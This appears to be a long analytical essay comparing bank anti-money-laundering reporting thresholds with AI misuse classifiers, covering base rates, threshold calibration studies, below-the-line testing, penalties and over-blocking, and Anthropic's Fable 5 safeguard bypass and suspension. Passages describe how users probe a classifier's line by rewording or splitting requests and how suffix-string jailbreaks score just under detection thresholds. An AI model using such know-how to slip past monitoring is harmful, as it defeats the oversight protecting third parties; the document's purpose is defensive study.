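The company knows what share of exchanges its classifier flags, and staff can estimate precision by reading a sample of them. Suppose the classifier flags 0.05 percent of exchanges and staff judge 2 percent of those to be misuse. If recall is 95 percent, about 1 exchange in 95,000 is misuse. At 50 percent recall, the rate is 1 in 50,000, and at 10 percent, it is 1 in 10,000. The company can measure recall on attacks that its own testers write, but not on real attacks.

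Sampling all traffic at random avoids depending on the classifier. But if 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 300,000 will contain three harmful exchanges on average, and there is a 5 percent chance that it will contain none. An AI reviewer with a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent could screen the sample, raising about 150 false alarms along with any real cases it recognized. Staff could read every exchange it flagged, but they would not see the misuse it missed, and they would have to guess at the purpose of dual-use questions.

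In biology, Anthropic offers evidence about attackers but not about how often they use its models. It cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. A few such programs among a very large number of students, patients and scientists would mean a tiny base rate, but the assessment doesn't show whether any of those programs sends requests to Claude.

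Cybersecurity misuse is probably more common, because many criminals can make money from it. Anthropic named financially motivated attackers among the people it expected to try to get around Fable 5's safeguards. For child sexual abuse images, reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of high-confidence flags from OpenAI's classifier, so abusive images can't be extremely rare compared with the classifier's false alarms.

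Misuse can also be rare among users but fairly common among exchanges. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to train competing models by extracting Claude's abilities, and an operation like that can send a huge number of requests from relatively few accounts.

Suppose a service has a million users. Ten are attackers who send 1,000 harmful requests each, and the rest send 10 harmless requests each. Then 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker, but about 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. With the classifier from the first example, about 66 percent of flagged requests would be harmful. But the classifier would also flag requests from about 5,000 innocent users, so only about 0.2 percent of flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

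The company could still find these attackers easily by counting each user's flags, since each attacker would have about 950 and almost every flagged innocent user would have just one. Counting wouldn't help against an attacker who sends only two or three requests.

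## Whether a threshold set in testing holds in use

The calculations so far and all three views depend on a detector making errors at the same rate in use as in testing. If it doesn't, a threshold chosen to raise 100 alerts a day might raise 500, or a classifier thought to stop 95 percent of attacks might stop only half. Error rates can change over time because the monitored activity changes or because people learn to avoid detection. They can also differ from the first day if the test cases didn't resemble real ones.

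### The $10,000 line

Banks automatically report cash transactions over $10,000, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent amount in 2023 would have been about $72,880, so inflation had cut the threshold's real value by 86 percent. If the threshold had kept up with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer of these reports every year since 2014.

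Institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal. But the IRS says nearly 67 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with at least one cash report. Both figures can be true because investigators look up a small number of people in a very large database. A higher threshold would mostly remove reports that nobody reads, but also some that investigators would have wanted.

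People can also stay under a threshold they know about. Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. In 1987 the Treasury told them to add up a customer's cash transactions within each business day, so four deposits of $3,000 on one Tuesday count as $12,000. The same deposits spread over four days aren't added together, so banks look for structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid the report. The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from a critic of the system, lists transactions below the $10,000 threshold among the most common reasons for filing a suspicious activity report.

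Criminals can reveal themselves by trying to stay under a reporting threshold. Someone with $65,000 in drug money needs at least seven deposits to keep each one below $10,000, which looks odd. If the threshold were $72,880, the same person could deposit everything at once, and the bank would have neither an automatic report nor a strange pattern to notice. But an honest restaurant that takes in $3,000 a day produces much the same pattern as a patient criminal, so a public threshold also creates false alarms just below it.

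Lawmakers and regulators are still debating where to set the reporting thresholds. The Senate Banking Committee's *STREAMLINE Act* would raise the threshold for currency transaction reports to $30,000, less than half of what inflation alone would justify. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the bill would also double the $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity reports and adjust the amounts every five years. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might raise the thresholds, though its current rule proposal doesn't. By September the Treasury was working on increases that would depend on how long a bank had known the customer, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

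Near the Mexican border, FinCEN has instead lowered the reporting threshold. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reports that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000. This lets investigators see activity below the usual threshold, but it also means reporting a great many ordinary customers. In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a broader 2020 proposal to make institutions keep records of some cross-border transfers from $250 instead of $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

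Users of an AI model can look for its classifier's line too, by rewording or splitting a request until the fallback notices stop.

### How banks test their own thresholds

Banks choose the thresholds in their own monitoring software, so they can change a threshold that stops working. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, describes how the bank sets them. The bank groups similar customers so that it knows what is normal for each group. It then describes a criminal method, writes a rule to detect it and sets the rule's threshold. One example rule raises an alert when more than 90 percent of deposited money leaves the account within seven days, so criminals can avoid it by waiting eight days.

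To find out whether the number is a good one, analysts review two samples:

- **Above-the-line testing** samples cases that raised an alert. If almost none deserved one, the bank can consider raising the threshold.
- **Below-the-line testing** samples cases that didn't raise an alert. If some of them should have, the bank may need to lower it.

Suppose a bank raises an alert when any small business deposits more than $20,000 in cash in 15 days (all numbers here are invented). It checks the alerts up to $25,000 and the cases from $15,000 to $20,000, which raised no alert, and does this separately for restaurants and dentists.

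| Customers and 15-day cash total | Cases | Reviewed | Worth investigating | Estimate for all cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Restaurants, $20,000–25,000 | 800 | 200 | 1 | 4 |
| Restaurants, $15,000–20,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Dentists, $20,000–25,000 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Dentists, $15,000–20,000 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |

Restaurants take a lot of cash and dentists usually don't, so a total that is normal for a restaurant may be unusual for a dentist. Without buying new software, the bank raises the restaurants' threshold to $25,000 and lowers the dentists' to $15,000. Alerts in these ranges fall from 820 to 80, while the rule catches an estimated 27 cases worth investigating, up from 16.

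The restaurant sample is the weak point, because finding one case in 200 is compatible with as many as about 20 among all 800. If there were 20, the old thresholds would have caught 32 cases and the new ones would catch 27. The bank would still save 740 reviews, but it would catch five fewer cases.

Larger samples reduce this uncertainty but take more of analysts' time, so Vis looked for a way to test fewer thresholds. The thesis compares five search strategies on simulated transactions, where the right answer is known. The best one tests the middle candidate, discards the half that the result rules out, and repeats. With 20 candidate thresholds and 264 reviews for each one tested, this takes at most five rounds, or 1,320 reviews, compared with up to 5,280 for testing every candidate. The method works only if suspicious cases get steadily rarer further below the line. A simulation can be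 designed to meet that condition, but real criminal activity may not meet it.

### Who checks the checking

Until this year, American regulators had detailed guidance on how a bank should validate its models, which means having people other than a model's builders test whether it works. The OCC, which regulates national banks, had a validation handbook, from which Vis took three main elements: examining the design, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its output with what actually happened.

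The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that handbook on April 17, along with 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement about anti-money-laundering models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced its own versions the same day. The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, but it isn't enforceable, and the OCC says supervisors won't criticize banks for ignoring it. It excludes generative AI and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind their design or use, which probably include many cash-deposit rules.

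Banks must still have someone independent test their anti-money-laundering program as a whole. FinCEN's overhaul of those programs was only a proposal in late October, according to *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026).

An independent check is useful only if the bank acts on it, and TD Bank didn't. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns about its transaction monitoring, but the program stayed "effectively static," according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. The Department of Justice found that the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 through 2022. The bank also deliberately excluded categories of transactions from automated monitoring, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the network that carries payments such as payroll. From January 2018 to April 2024,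 the software did not monitor 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion.

FinCEN fined the bank a record $1.3 billion in 2024 and found that it had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The OCC (2024) fined it another $450 million.

No threshold could have fixed this. If launderers had spread their money evenly across the bank's transactions, a perfect detector on the monitored 8 percent would have caught only 8 percent of it. Lowering the thresholds would only have produced more alerts from the same 8 percent. Below-the-line testing of the existing rules wouldn't have revealed the gap either, because no rule was applied to the excluded transactions. The remedy is to list every type of transaction the bank handles and check that something monitors each one. AI companies need the same kind of list. Anthropic's contractor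 chats, for example, went without bioweapon filters for eleven months.

### From curated prompts to real users

AI developers often run a classifier on harmless prompts and set its threshold at the score that only a small share of those prompts exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a threshold still works on prompts from real users.

They studied four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal computations, as the probe in Anthropic's two-stage system does, and added a simpler detector that looks only at how unusual the text is. They ran all five on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. For each pairing of detector and model, they set the threshold to flag 5 percent of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they applied that threshold to 500 harmless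 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real people typed.

One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 examples, half harmless and half malicious. Its false-positive rate on real users' prompts was 2.3 to 5.4 times the target.

| Chat model | False-positive rate, threshold from curated prompts | False-positive rate, threshold from real prompts | Attacks caught, threshold from real prompts |
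|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

The main problem was where the prompts came from, rather than how few there were. With a sample of only 200, chance alone could plausibly push the false-alarm rate to about 9 percent, but MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of real prompts. MTK gave curated prompts lower danger scores than real ones, so a threshold that only 5 percent of curated prompts exceeded was too low for real users. Dolly had also supplied 300 of MTK's 800 harmless examples, which may have led MTK to score other Dolly prompts as especially safe.

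The problem extended beyond MTK to WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, where the curated thresholds exceeded the 5 percent target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

Setting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms but lowered recall. On Llama 2, the average share of attacks MTK caught across twelve types fell from 96.5 percent with the curated threshold to 57 percent. The earlier figure was so high partly because the curated threshold was low enough to also flag almost a quarter of harmless real prompts. A recall figure means little unless the false-positive rate reported with it comes from realistic traffic.

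The averages also don't show some nearly complete failures. One type of attack adds a specially chosen string of text to the end of a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4 percent of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent, because almost all of them scored just under the threshold. With a threshold that raised the false-positive rate to 7.6 percent, it caught all of them.

These were small models and research detectors, and the attackers did not try to adapt to the detectors, so the results don't show how well a commercial classifier's threshold transfers. Anthropic's December 2025 trial avoided this mistake by measuring refusals on live traffic. Still, in the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, a false-positive rate 5.4 times as high would raise false alarms from about 5,000 to about 27,000 and cut precision from about 2 percent to about 0.35 percent.

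### What conformal calibration guarantees

A statistical method called conformal calibration can put a firm limit on the false-positive rate before a detector goes into use. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested it on email in October. It works as follows:

1. Finish the classifier and stop changing it.
2. Collect n cases that are known to be innocent, and score them all.
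3. When a new case arrives, count how many of the innocent cases scored at least as high. Call that number k.
4. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (n + 1), and flag the case if p is no higher than the target rate.

With 2,000 innocent emails and a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the system flags a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high or higher. If the new email is innocent and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land at any rank among the 2,001, so its chance of being in the top 20 is 20 in 2,001, just under 1 percent. Even a useless classifier would keep its false alarms under 1 percent this way, though it would catch almost nothing.

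A lower false-positive target requires more innocent cases, because the lowest possible value of p with n innocent cases is 1/(n + 1). A company that wants a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent needs at least 1,999 innocent cases before the system can flag anything.

The researchers compared this with the usual practice of picking a threshold that looks right on a validation set. They used BERT, an older and smaller language model, which they trained on emails, and two general models, which they only prompted for the probability that an email was phishing. The unwanted emails in the test were a mix of phishing and ordinary spam. The target was again 1 percent.

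| Classifier | Usual threshold: false-positive rate | Usual threshold: recall | Conformal: false-positive rate | Conformal: recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all met the target, but GPT-4o missed almost half of the unwanted emails. It had used only ten different scores, such as 0.8 and 0.9, so few thresholds were possible. One gave 1.5 percent false positives, which was too many, and the next one up gave 0.1 percent. The researchers would reject such a classifier for this job. Averaging three separate answers from GPT-4o gave finer scores and a recall of 73.2 percent, with about 0.5 percent false positives.

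The guarantee holds only if the new innocent cases and the ones used for calibration are what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1 percent, twice the target. If the two groups differ by ε, roughly the share of cases that would have to change to make them match, the limit on the false-positive rate rises from the target to the target plus ε. With a target of 0.05 percent, a difference of 1 percent raises the limit to 1.05 percent, 21 times the target.

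Conformal calibration's guarantee holds only if the calibration prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts seen in use, and curated prompts break this condition. A threshold calibrated this way on Dolly would have had a valid guarantee for similar prompts but would still have produced far too many false alarms for real users, because the method corrects for a sample's small size and not for its failure to represent real use.

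An AI company would also have trouble collecting the innocent cases. Those it can confirm aren't a random sample, because they tend to be the easy ones to clear. A virologist's request that nobody can confidently call innocent would probably be left out, although false alarms do the most harm on requests like this. If some attackers' requests are included by mistake, their high scores raise the threshold and help later attackers get through. Every change to the classifier also voids the guarantee until the company has scored a new set of innocent cases, which matters for a company that retrains its classifiers within months of launch.

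### Looking below an AI classifier's line

Below-the-line testing is the bank practice most worth copying because it reveals at least some of a classifier's misses. Conformal calibration doesn't protect against misses, and a false-positive rate measured on live traffic doesn't reveal them.

In the example of 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful and the classifier misses 5. Finding one of those 5 by reading unflagged exchanges at random would take about 2 million reviews on average. But if 4 of the 5 are among the 10,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold, a random sample of 2,500 of those 10,000 would contain one on average. If the classifier's recall were 50 percent instead of 95, and four-fifths of the misses were in that range, a sample of the same size would contain about ten. From that, the company could see that its 95 percent figure was badly wrong, which it might not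 have learned from its own test attacks.

Sampling exchanges just below the threshold works only if the classifier's misses cluster there. Most of the text-string attacks on Llama 2 did, so such a sample would have exposed them quickly. Careful attackers' exchanges may score close to zero, so a company also needs samples from much lower scores and attacks written by its own testers. If a classifier has a safety margin, almost all exchanges just below the threshold should be harmless, and even a few dangerous ones would suggest that the margin is too narrow.

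Anthropic's two-stage design already produces a natural group to sample, the exchanges that the probe escalates and the second stage clears. Because the probe flagged these exchanges, missed attacks are likely to be more common among them than in ordinary traffic.

Reviewers would still have to guess at the purpose of dual-use questions, and they would be reading the private conversations of people who are nearly all innocent. They also can't sample exchanges that the company has agreed not to keep.

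Retraining a classifier to catch attacks it missed can make it miss others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's malicious examples with text-string attacks. On Llama 3, detection of those attacks rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change cut detection of the other types from 47.2 to 9.5 percent and didn't improve detection of the text-string attacks. A company that retrains its classifier on the misses it finds therefore has to retest it on every other type of attack.

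Anthropic has published refusal rates from live traffic and results from paid attackers. Neither is a below-the-line test, though Anthropic could have run one without publishing it. The August change to Fable 5's biology classifier was a good occasion for one. A bank that raised a threshold would sample the cases between the old threshold and the new one. Anthropic could likewise sample the requests that the June classifier blocked and the August classifier lets through. The share that experts judged dangerous would indicate how much risk Anthropic took on to get its 85 percent drop in fallbacks.

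## Whether penalties for missed cases lead to over-reporting and over-blocking

A bank or an AI company can measure its detector's errors accurately and still choose a bad threshold, because some of the harm from those errors falls on other people. Regulators fine banks for cases they miss but not for needless reports. If this makes banks report too much, as Takáts's crying-wolf model predicts, better software alone won't fix low precision. AI companies could face similar pressure to block too much.

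### American fines, filings and prosecutions

Takáts compared his model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution, including what individuals paid, rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But federal cases in which money laundering was the most serious offense peaked in 1999, then fell and were roughly flat after 2001.

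The model predicts this combination of higher fines, more reports and fewer prosecutions, but prosecutions began to fall before the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and FinCEN's first fines over SARs in 2002. Neither can have started the decline, though the earlier rise in other fines might have.

The test is also hard to fail, because in the model prosecutions can rise with fines at first, fall once fines are too high, or stay flat if the government investigates harder at the same time. American prosecutions did all three within eight years, and Takáts counts each as consistent with his predictions.

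The data also doesn't show whether the average report became less useful, which is how fines reduce prosecutions in the model. Prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after September 11. The count leaves out anyone whose laundering charge was secondary to a more serious one, such as drug trafficking. Takáts rightly says only that the evidence is "consistent with" his model.

FinCEN's warnings at the time are more direct evidence of banks' motives. In 2005 it wrote that institutions increasingly believed they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." But FinCEN was judging those motives from the outside, and a later director thought the problem had passed.

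### Why Dutch reports fell

If high fines cause over-reporting, a country with low fines should have less of it. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compared the United States with the Netherlands, where banks risked very little by not reporting.

| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per million people | 3,102 in 2005, 1,532 in 2007 | 2,152 in 2007, 2,400 in 2008 |
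| Penalties for failing to report | At most €150,000, usually far less | $24 million to $80 million in four prominent cases |
| Laundering convictions per million people | About 12 a year, 2002–2007 | About 3 in 2005 |
| Who decides whether a transaction is suspicious | Businesses report unusual ones, and a state agency picks out the suspicious ones | The bank |

Dividing 1,200 Dutch convictions by six years and a population of about 16 million gives a rate of about 12.5 per million people a year; Unger and van Waarden give it as 15. Both figures are several times the American rate. Dutch laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, while reports fell by half. The state agency judged 48 percent of the banks' 2007 reports to be suspicious.

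Low fines alone can't explain the fall in reports, because Dutch fines were already low before 2005. That year, the government raised one automatic reporting threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 and added a criterion that relied on a bank's own judgment. A higher threshold cuts reports whatever the fines are. The low fines may explain why Dutch banks used their new discretion to report less, whereas banks elsewhere reported more.

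The fall also depends on leaving out money transfer companies such as Western Union, which filed 88 percent of all Dutch reports in 2007. Unger and van Waarden excluded them because two large companies had recently become subject to the reporting requirement, and most of their transfers would have been too small to report in the United States. With money transfer companies included, reports rose from 172,873 in 2006 to 214,040 in 2007. The excluded reports weren't noticeably worse, since the agency judged 22 percent of them suspicious, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

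Convictions are weak evidence that the reports got better. The Netherlands made laundering a separate offense only in 2001, so convictions would probably have risen over the next few years anyway. Because cases take time, some of the 2007 convictions may have begun with reports from before reporting fell. The Dutch agency could also check each report against police, tax and social security records, which would make even mediocre reports more useful.

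Whatever the cause, the high quality doesn't seem to have lasted. The agency judged 21 percent of all reports suspicious in 2007. The Dutch figure for 2024 was under 3.5 percent, though businesses' reporting duties may have changed in between.

Unger and van Waarden think the comparison supports Takáts, but doubt the United States could copy the Dutch approach by cutting fines. American companies also worry about lawsuits, juries and unpredictable regulators. In 2005 the country had 373 lawyers per 100,000 people, compared with 84 in the Netherlands. A bank used to this may keep filing reports out of caution even if one type of fine shrinks.

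### Banks that report too little

Banks also have a reason to report too little, because criminals can be profitable customers. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, studies whether banks that need money relax their standards. A lax bank reports a smaller share of its suspicious customers, but criminals learn which banks are lax and move there. If enough of them do, the lax bank files more SARs than a strict one.

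Suppose a strict bank has 100 suspicious customers and reports 80 of them. A lax bank has attracted 200 because of its reputation and reports half of them, so it files 100 reports. A regulator that counts reports would think the lax bank is more diligent, although it missed 100 suspicious customers and the strict bank missed 20.

The researchers compared SAR filings across American counties. Counties where a few banks held most of the deposits, and so faced less competition, had fewer SARs. A typical increase in this concentration (one standard deviation) was associated with 11 to 16 percent fewer SARs. Counties whose banks were more profitable or had more capital also had fewer SARs.

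Such counties might have less crime, so the researchers looked for a change in banks' finances that was unrelated to local crime. Shale gas drilling brought unexpected deposits to banks near the wells, and the benefits spread to the same banks' branches in other states. SARs fell in the counties with those branches. The results also held after accounting for reports from casinos and money services businesses, which the researchers used as a rough measure of local crime.

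This is stronger causal evidence than the American time series or the Dutch comparison, but it shows most directly that richer banks file fewer SARs. The claim that poorer banks are laxer comes from a statistical model, because nobody can observe the customers a bank should have reported but didn't.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether banks file extra SARs to protect themselves from fines. They reasoned that if banks do this, the number of SARs shouldn't predict later violations. It did, so they concluded that the extra reports came from riskier customers. That is plausible, but a bank that knows its regulator is unhappy also has a strong reason to file more SARs before it is penalized, which would produce the same pattern.

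The study also can't show what happens when fines rise nationally. It compares counties in the same state and year, so it can't detect a change that affects all of them equally, such as a uniform increase in defensive filing at every bank in the country.

Both findings can therefore be true. Takáts's model also predicts that a bank won't monitor at all if the fine is too low. A bank can over-report the customers its software flags and still avoid looking closely at a profitable line of business. TD Bank left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored while American banks as a whole were filing record numbers of SARs.

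### How examiners make filing the safe choice

Few banks ever receive a huge fine, but all of them are examined regularly, and these examinations can also encourage over-reporting. Suppose software flags the restaurant owner's cash deposits, and an analyst decides they are ordinary takings, closes the alert and writes down why. Later, an examiner who may already know the outcome reads the explanation and finds it inadequate. The bank tells its analysts to be more careful, and the next time one of them has a similar case, filing a report is easier than closing the alert.

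An examiner has little reason to criticize a bank for filing a needless suspicious activity report (SAR), and the bank doesn't risk a fine or a successful lawsuit by filing one.

Documenting decisions not to file makes the imbalance worse. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* says that John Hurley, the Treasury official who complained about useless SARs, acknowledged the industry's complaint that this documentation had become "increasingly onerous." In the earlier illustration of Takáts's model, a report cost $50, and the bank reported everything once the fine passed $450,000. If documenting a decision not to report costs $40, filing costs only $10 more than closing the alert, and the bank reports everything once the fine passes $90,000.

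Examinations can also lead banks to treat advice as mandatory. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb," that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, banks and examiners came to treat this as a requirement to review each reported customer again. On FinCEN's suggested timetable, a bank files its first SAR on day 30 and further ones on days 150, 240 and 330. A customer whose behavior doesn't change can therefore account for four SARs in a year, though the later ones may give investigators little new information.

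### What FinCEN has changed and what it has proposed

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other federal regulators issued guidance on these habits. Banks don't have to document a decision not to file a SAR, and if they do, a short statement is usually enough. They don't have to separately review a customer after filing a SAR. Cash transactions near $10,000 don't require a SAR unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the automatic cash report.

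In Takáts's terms, dropping the paperwork for closed alerts works like his proposed fee on reports, because it makes filing more burdensome relative to not filing. Ending the repeat reviews should reduce repeat SARs, but it also makes the first SAR less burdensome, since filing one no longer commits the bank to months of extra work.

The guidance doesn't change the law, and a cautious bank may keep documenting its decisions in case an examiner asks. Most of 2025 came before the guidance, so that year's filing totals can't show whether it worked.

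Regulators also tried to make it easier to clear up a suspicion without filing. In September 2026 they confirmed that a bank may ask a customer what a transaction is for or where the money came from, as long as the bank doesn't reveal that a SAR exists, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The bank could ask the restaurant owner about the deposits.

The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would go further by changing what regulators can punish. It separates the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering program from its operation:

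- **Design** includes assessing the bank's risks, writing controls to match them, arranging independent tests, training staff and appointing a responsible officer in the United States.
- **Operation** is whether the bank carries out that program in practice.

A bank with a properly designed program would face enforcement by FinCEN, or major action by its regulator, only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days to review a major action before taking it. Criminal liability and regulators' power to act against a badly designed program would stay the same.

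Under this rule, one badly judged alert about a restaurant shouldn't lead to a major penalty, but TD Bank's failures still could. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026), FinCEN's examples of serious failures include a monitoring system that misses "material volumes or types of transactions." FinCEN also warns banks against "paper programs" that only appear to meet the requirements.

The proposal is therefore designed to reduce the penalty for an isolated missed case but not for negligence. This is sensible, given evidence that banks can report both too much and too little. A general cut in fines might reduce defensive filing, but it would also make it cheaper for a bank under financial pressure to accept criminals as customers.

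The boundary between design and operation isn't always clear. A bank has to update its design whenever it has reason to know that its risks have changed significantly. An examiner who finds a missed case could argue that it reveals an outdated design, which the rule doesn't protect. K2 Integrity notes that failing to update would carry the highest enforcement risk. It also notes that banks will need to document which decisions belong to design, which could bring back some of the paperwork in a different form.

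K2 Integrity's other objections are about how examiners will use the rule. Many of FinCEN's most important expectations are in the introduction to the proposal rather than in the rule itself, so their legal weight is less certain. The rule also leaves unclear whether banks should move resources toward the government's list of priority threats or just take note of it. A bank that isn't sure may continue to act defensively. In 2020, commenters on an earlier FinCEN reform warned that unclear or inconsistent examiners make it hard to set priorities.

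The Federal Reserve didn't join the other regulators' proposal in April but published a matching one in July. As of late October 2026, neither was final. FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after a final rule, so banks will work under the current system until at least late 2027.

Regulators still impose large penalties. In August, FinCEN fined a UBS brokerage unit $125 million for willful violations, its second action against the unit. In October, Bank of America received a $1.2 billion fine for failures related to illicit finance (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*). Morrison Foerster describes recent enforcement as aimed at willful misconduct and repeat offenders, which fits the direction of the proposed rule. But a compliance officer who reads about a billion-dollar fine may still decide that filing an extra SAR is safer.

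### The order that took Fable 5 offline

AI companies don't have examiners who read their closed alerts, but a reported miss has had serious consequences for one of them, Anthropic. In the month before it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also gave the model an unusually wide safety margin in cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, its counterpart for approved users. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

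Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, working with the government and Amazon, trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned on July 1, after 19 days offline. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

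At most, the government's order caused the Fable 5 cybersecurity false alarms that came from the added classifier. Anthropic had already chosen the wide safety margin before then. Perhaps not all of the added classifier's false alarms were a result of the order either, because Anthropic might have responded to Amazon's report even if the government had done nothing. The order clearly added urgency, since Anthropic couldn't sell its newest model until the government was satisfied.

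Whether the added classifier was worth its false alarms depends on how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and blocking it in Fable 5 prevented very little. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have worried that the same method would work on more dangerous requests. Anthropic also said that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

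The episode is a clear example of a company blocking more harmless requests after an official response to a missed case. It is only one case, and most of the public information about it comes from the company, so it doesn't show that AI companies generally over-block because they fear the government.

### When customers want fewer blocks

Customers usually push an AI company in the opposite direction. The cost-ratio rule shows how either pressure can lead to a bad threshold. Suppose wrongly blocking a coding request wastes $1 of the user's time but costs the company only 10 cents in lost business, while answering a malicious request does $100 of harm on average, mostly to people who aren't customers.

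| Whose costs count | False alarm | Miss | Block if the chance of misuse is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone's | $1 | $100 | 1 in 101 |
| The company's, with little risk of a penalty | $0.10 | $1 | 1 in 11 |
| The company's, with a severe penalty | $0.10 | $1,000 | 1 in 10,001 |

Without a penalty, the company lets through requests it should block. With a severe one, it blocks requests even when their probability of misuse is only about a hundredth of the best threshold. A penalty improves the company's decision only if it roughly matches the harm of a miss, which a penalty that is the same for trivial and dangerous misses can't do.

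Competition discourages AI companies from over-blocking, because a programmer who runs into a block can switch to another company's model. Banks don't face this pressure over SARs, because SARs are secret and customers can't respond to one by taking their business elsewhere. The risk of losing users may be why Anthropic promised to refine its coding classifier the same day it announced the classifier.

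That pressure depends on how many people a block affects. In August Anthropic greatly reduced the blocks on everyday biology questions but kept virology and toxicology restricted. Many more of its customers are students and patients than virologists. But students' and patients' questions are also less dangerous, so Anthropic could have made the same decision by carefully weighing the risks.

Commercial pressure can also lead a company to block more. Anthropic said it accepted extra false alarms to make Fable 5's other abilities widely available. The strict classifier let the company sell a powerful model to the public instead of keeping it for vetted partners. Blocked requests go to an older model, so a false alarm is less likely to lose a customer.

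If attackers choose among AI companies the way Gao and colleagues think launderers choose among banks, the company with the loosest safeguards will attract the most misuse, so it might flag more requests than a stricter competitor. A government that judged companies by their number of flags or bans could then mistake the laxest company for the most careful one.

Anthropic has proposed a way to match the response to the seriousness of a miss. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for bypasses in June, based on four questions:

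- How far does the bypass take a user beyond what other available tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

On this scale, a bypass that gives no more help than weaker models already offer would score low on the first question. Like FinCEN's "significant or systemic" test, the scale would let officials treat a minor miss differently from a serious one. It has a similar weakness, because the companies drafting it would benefit if it rated most bypasses as minor.

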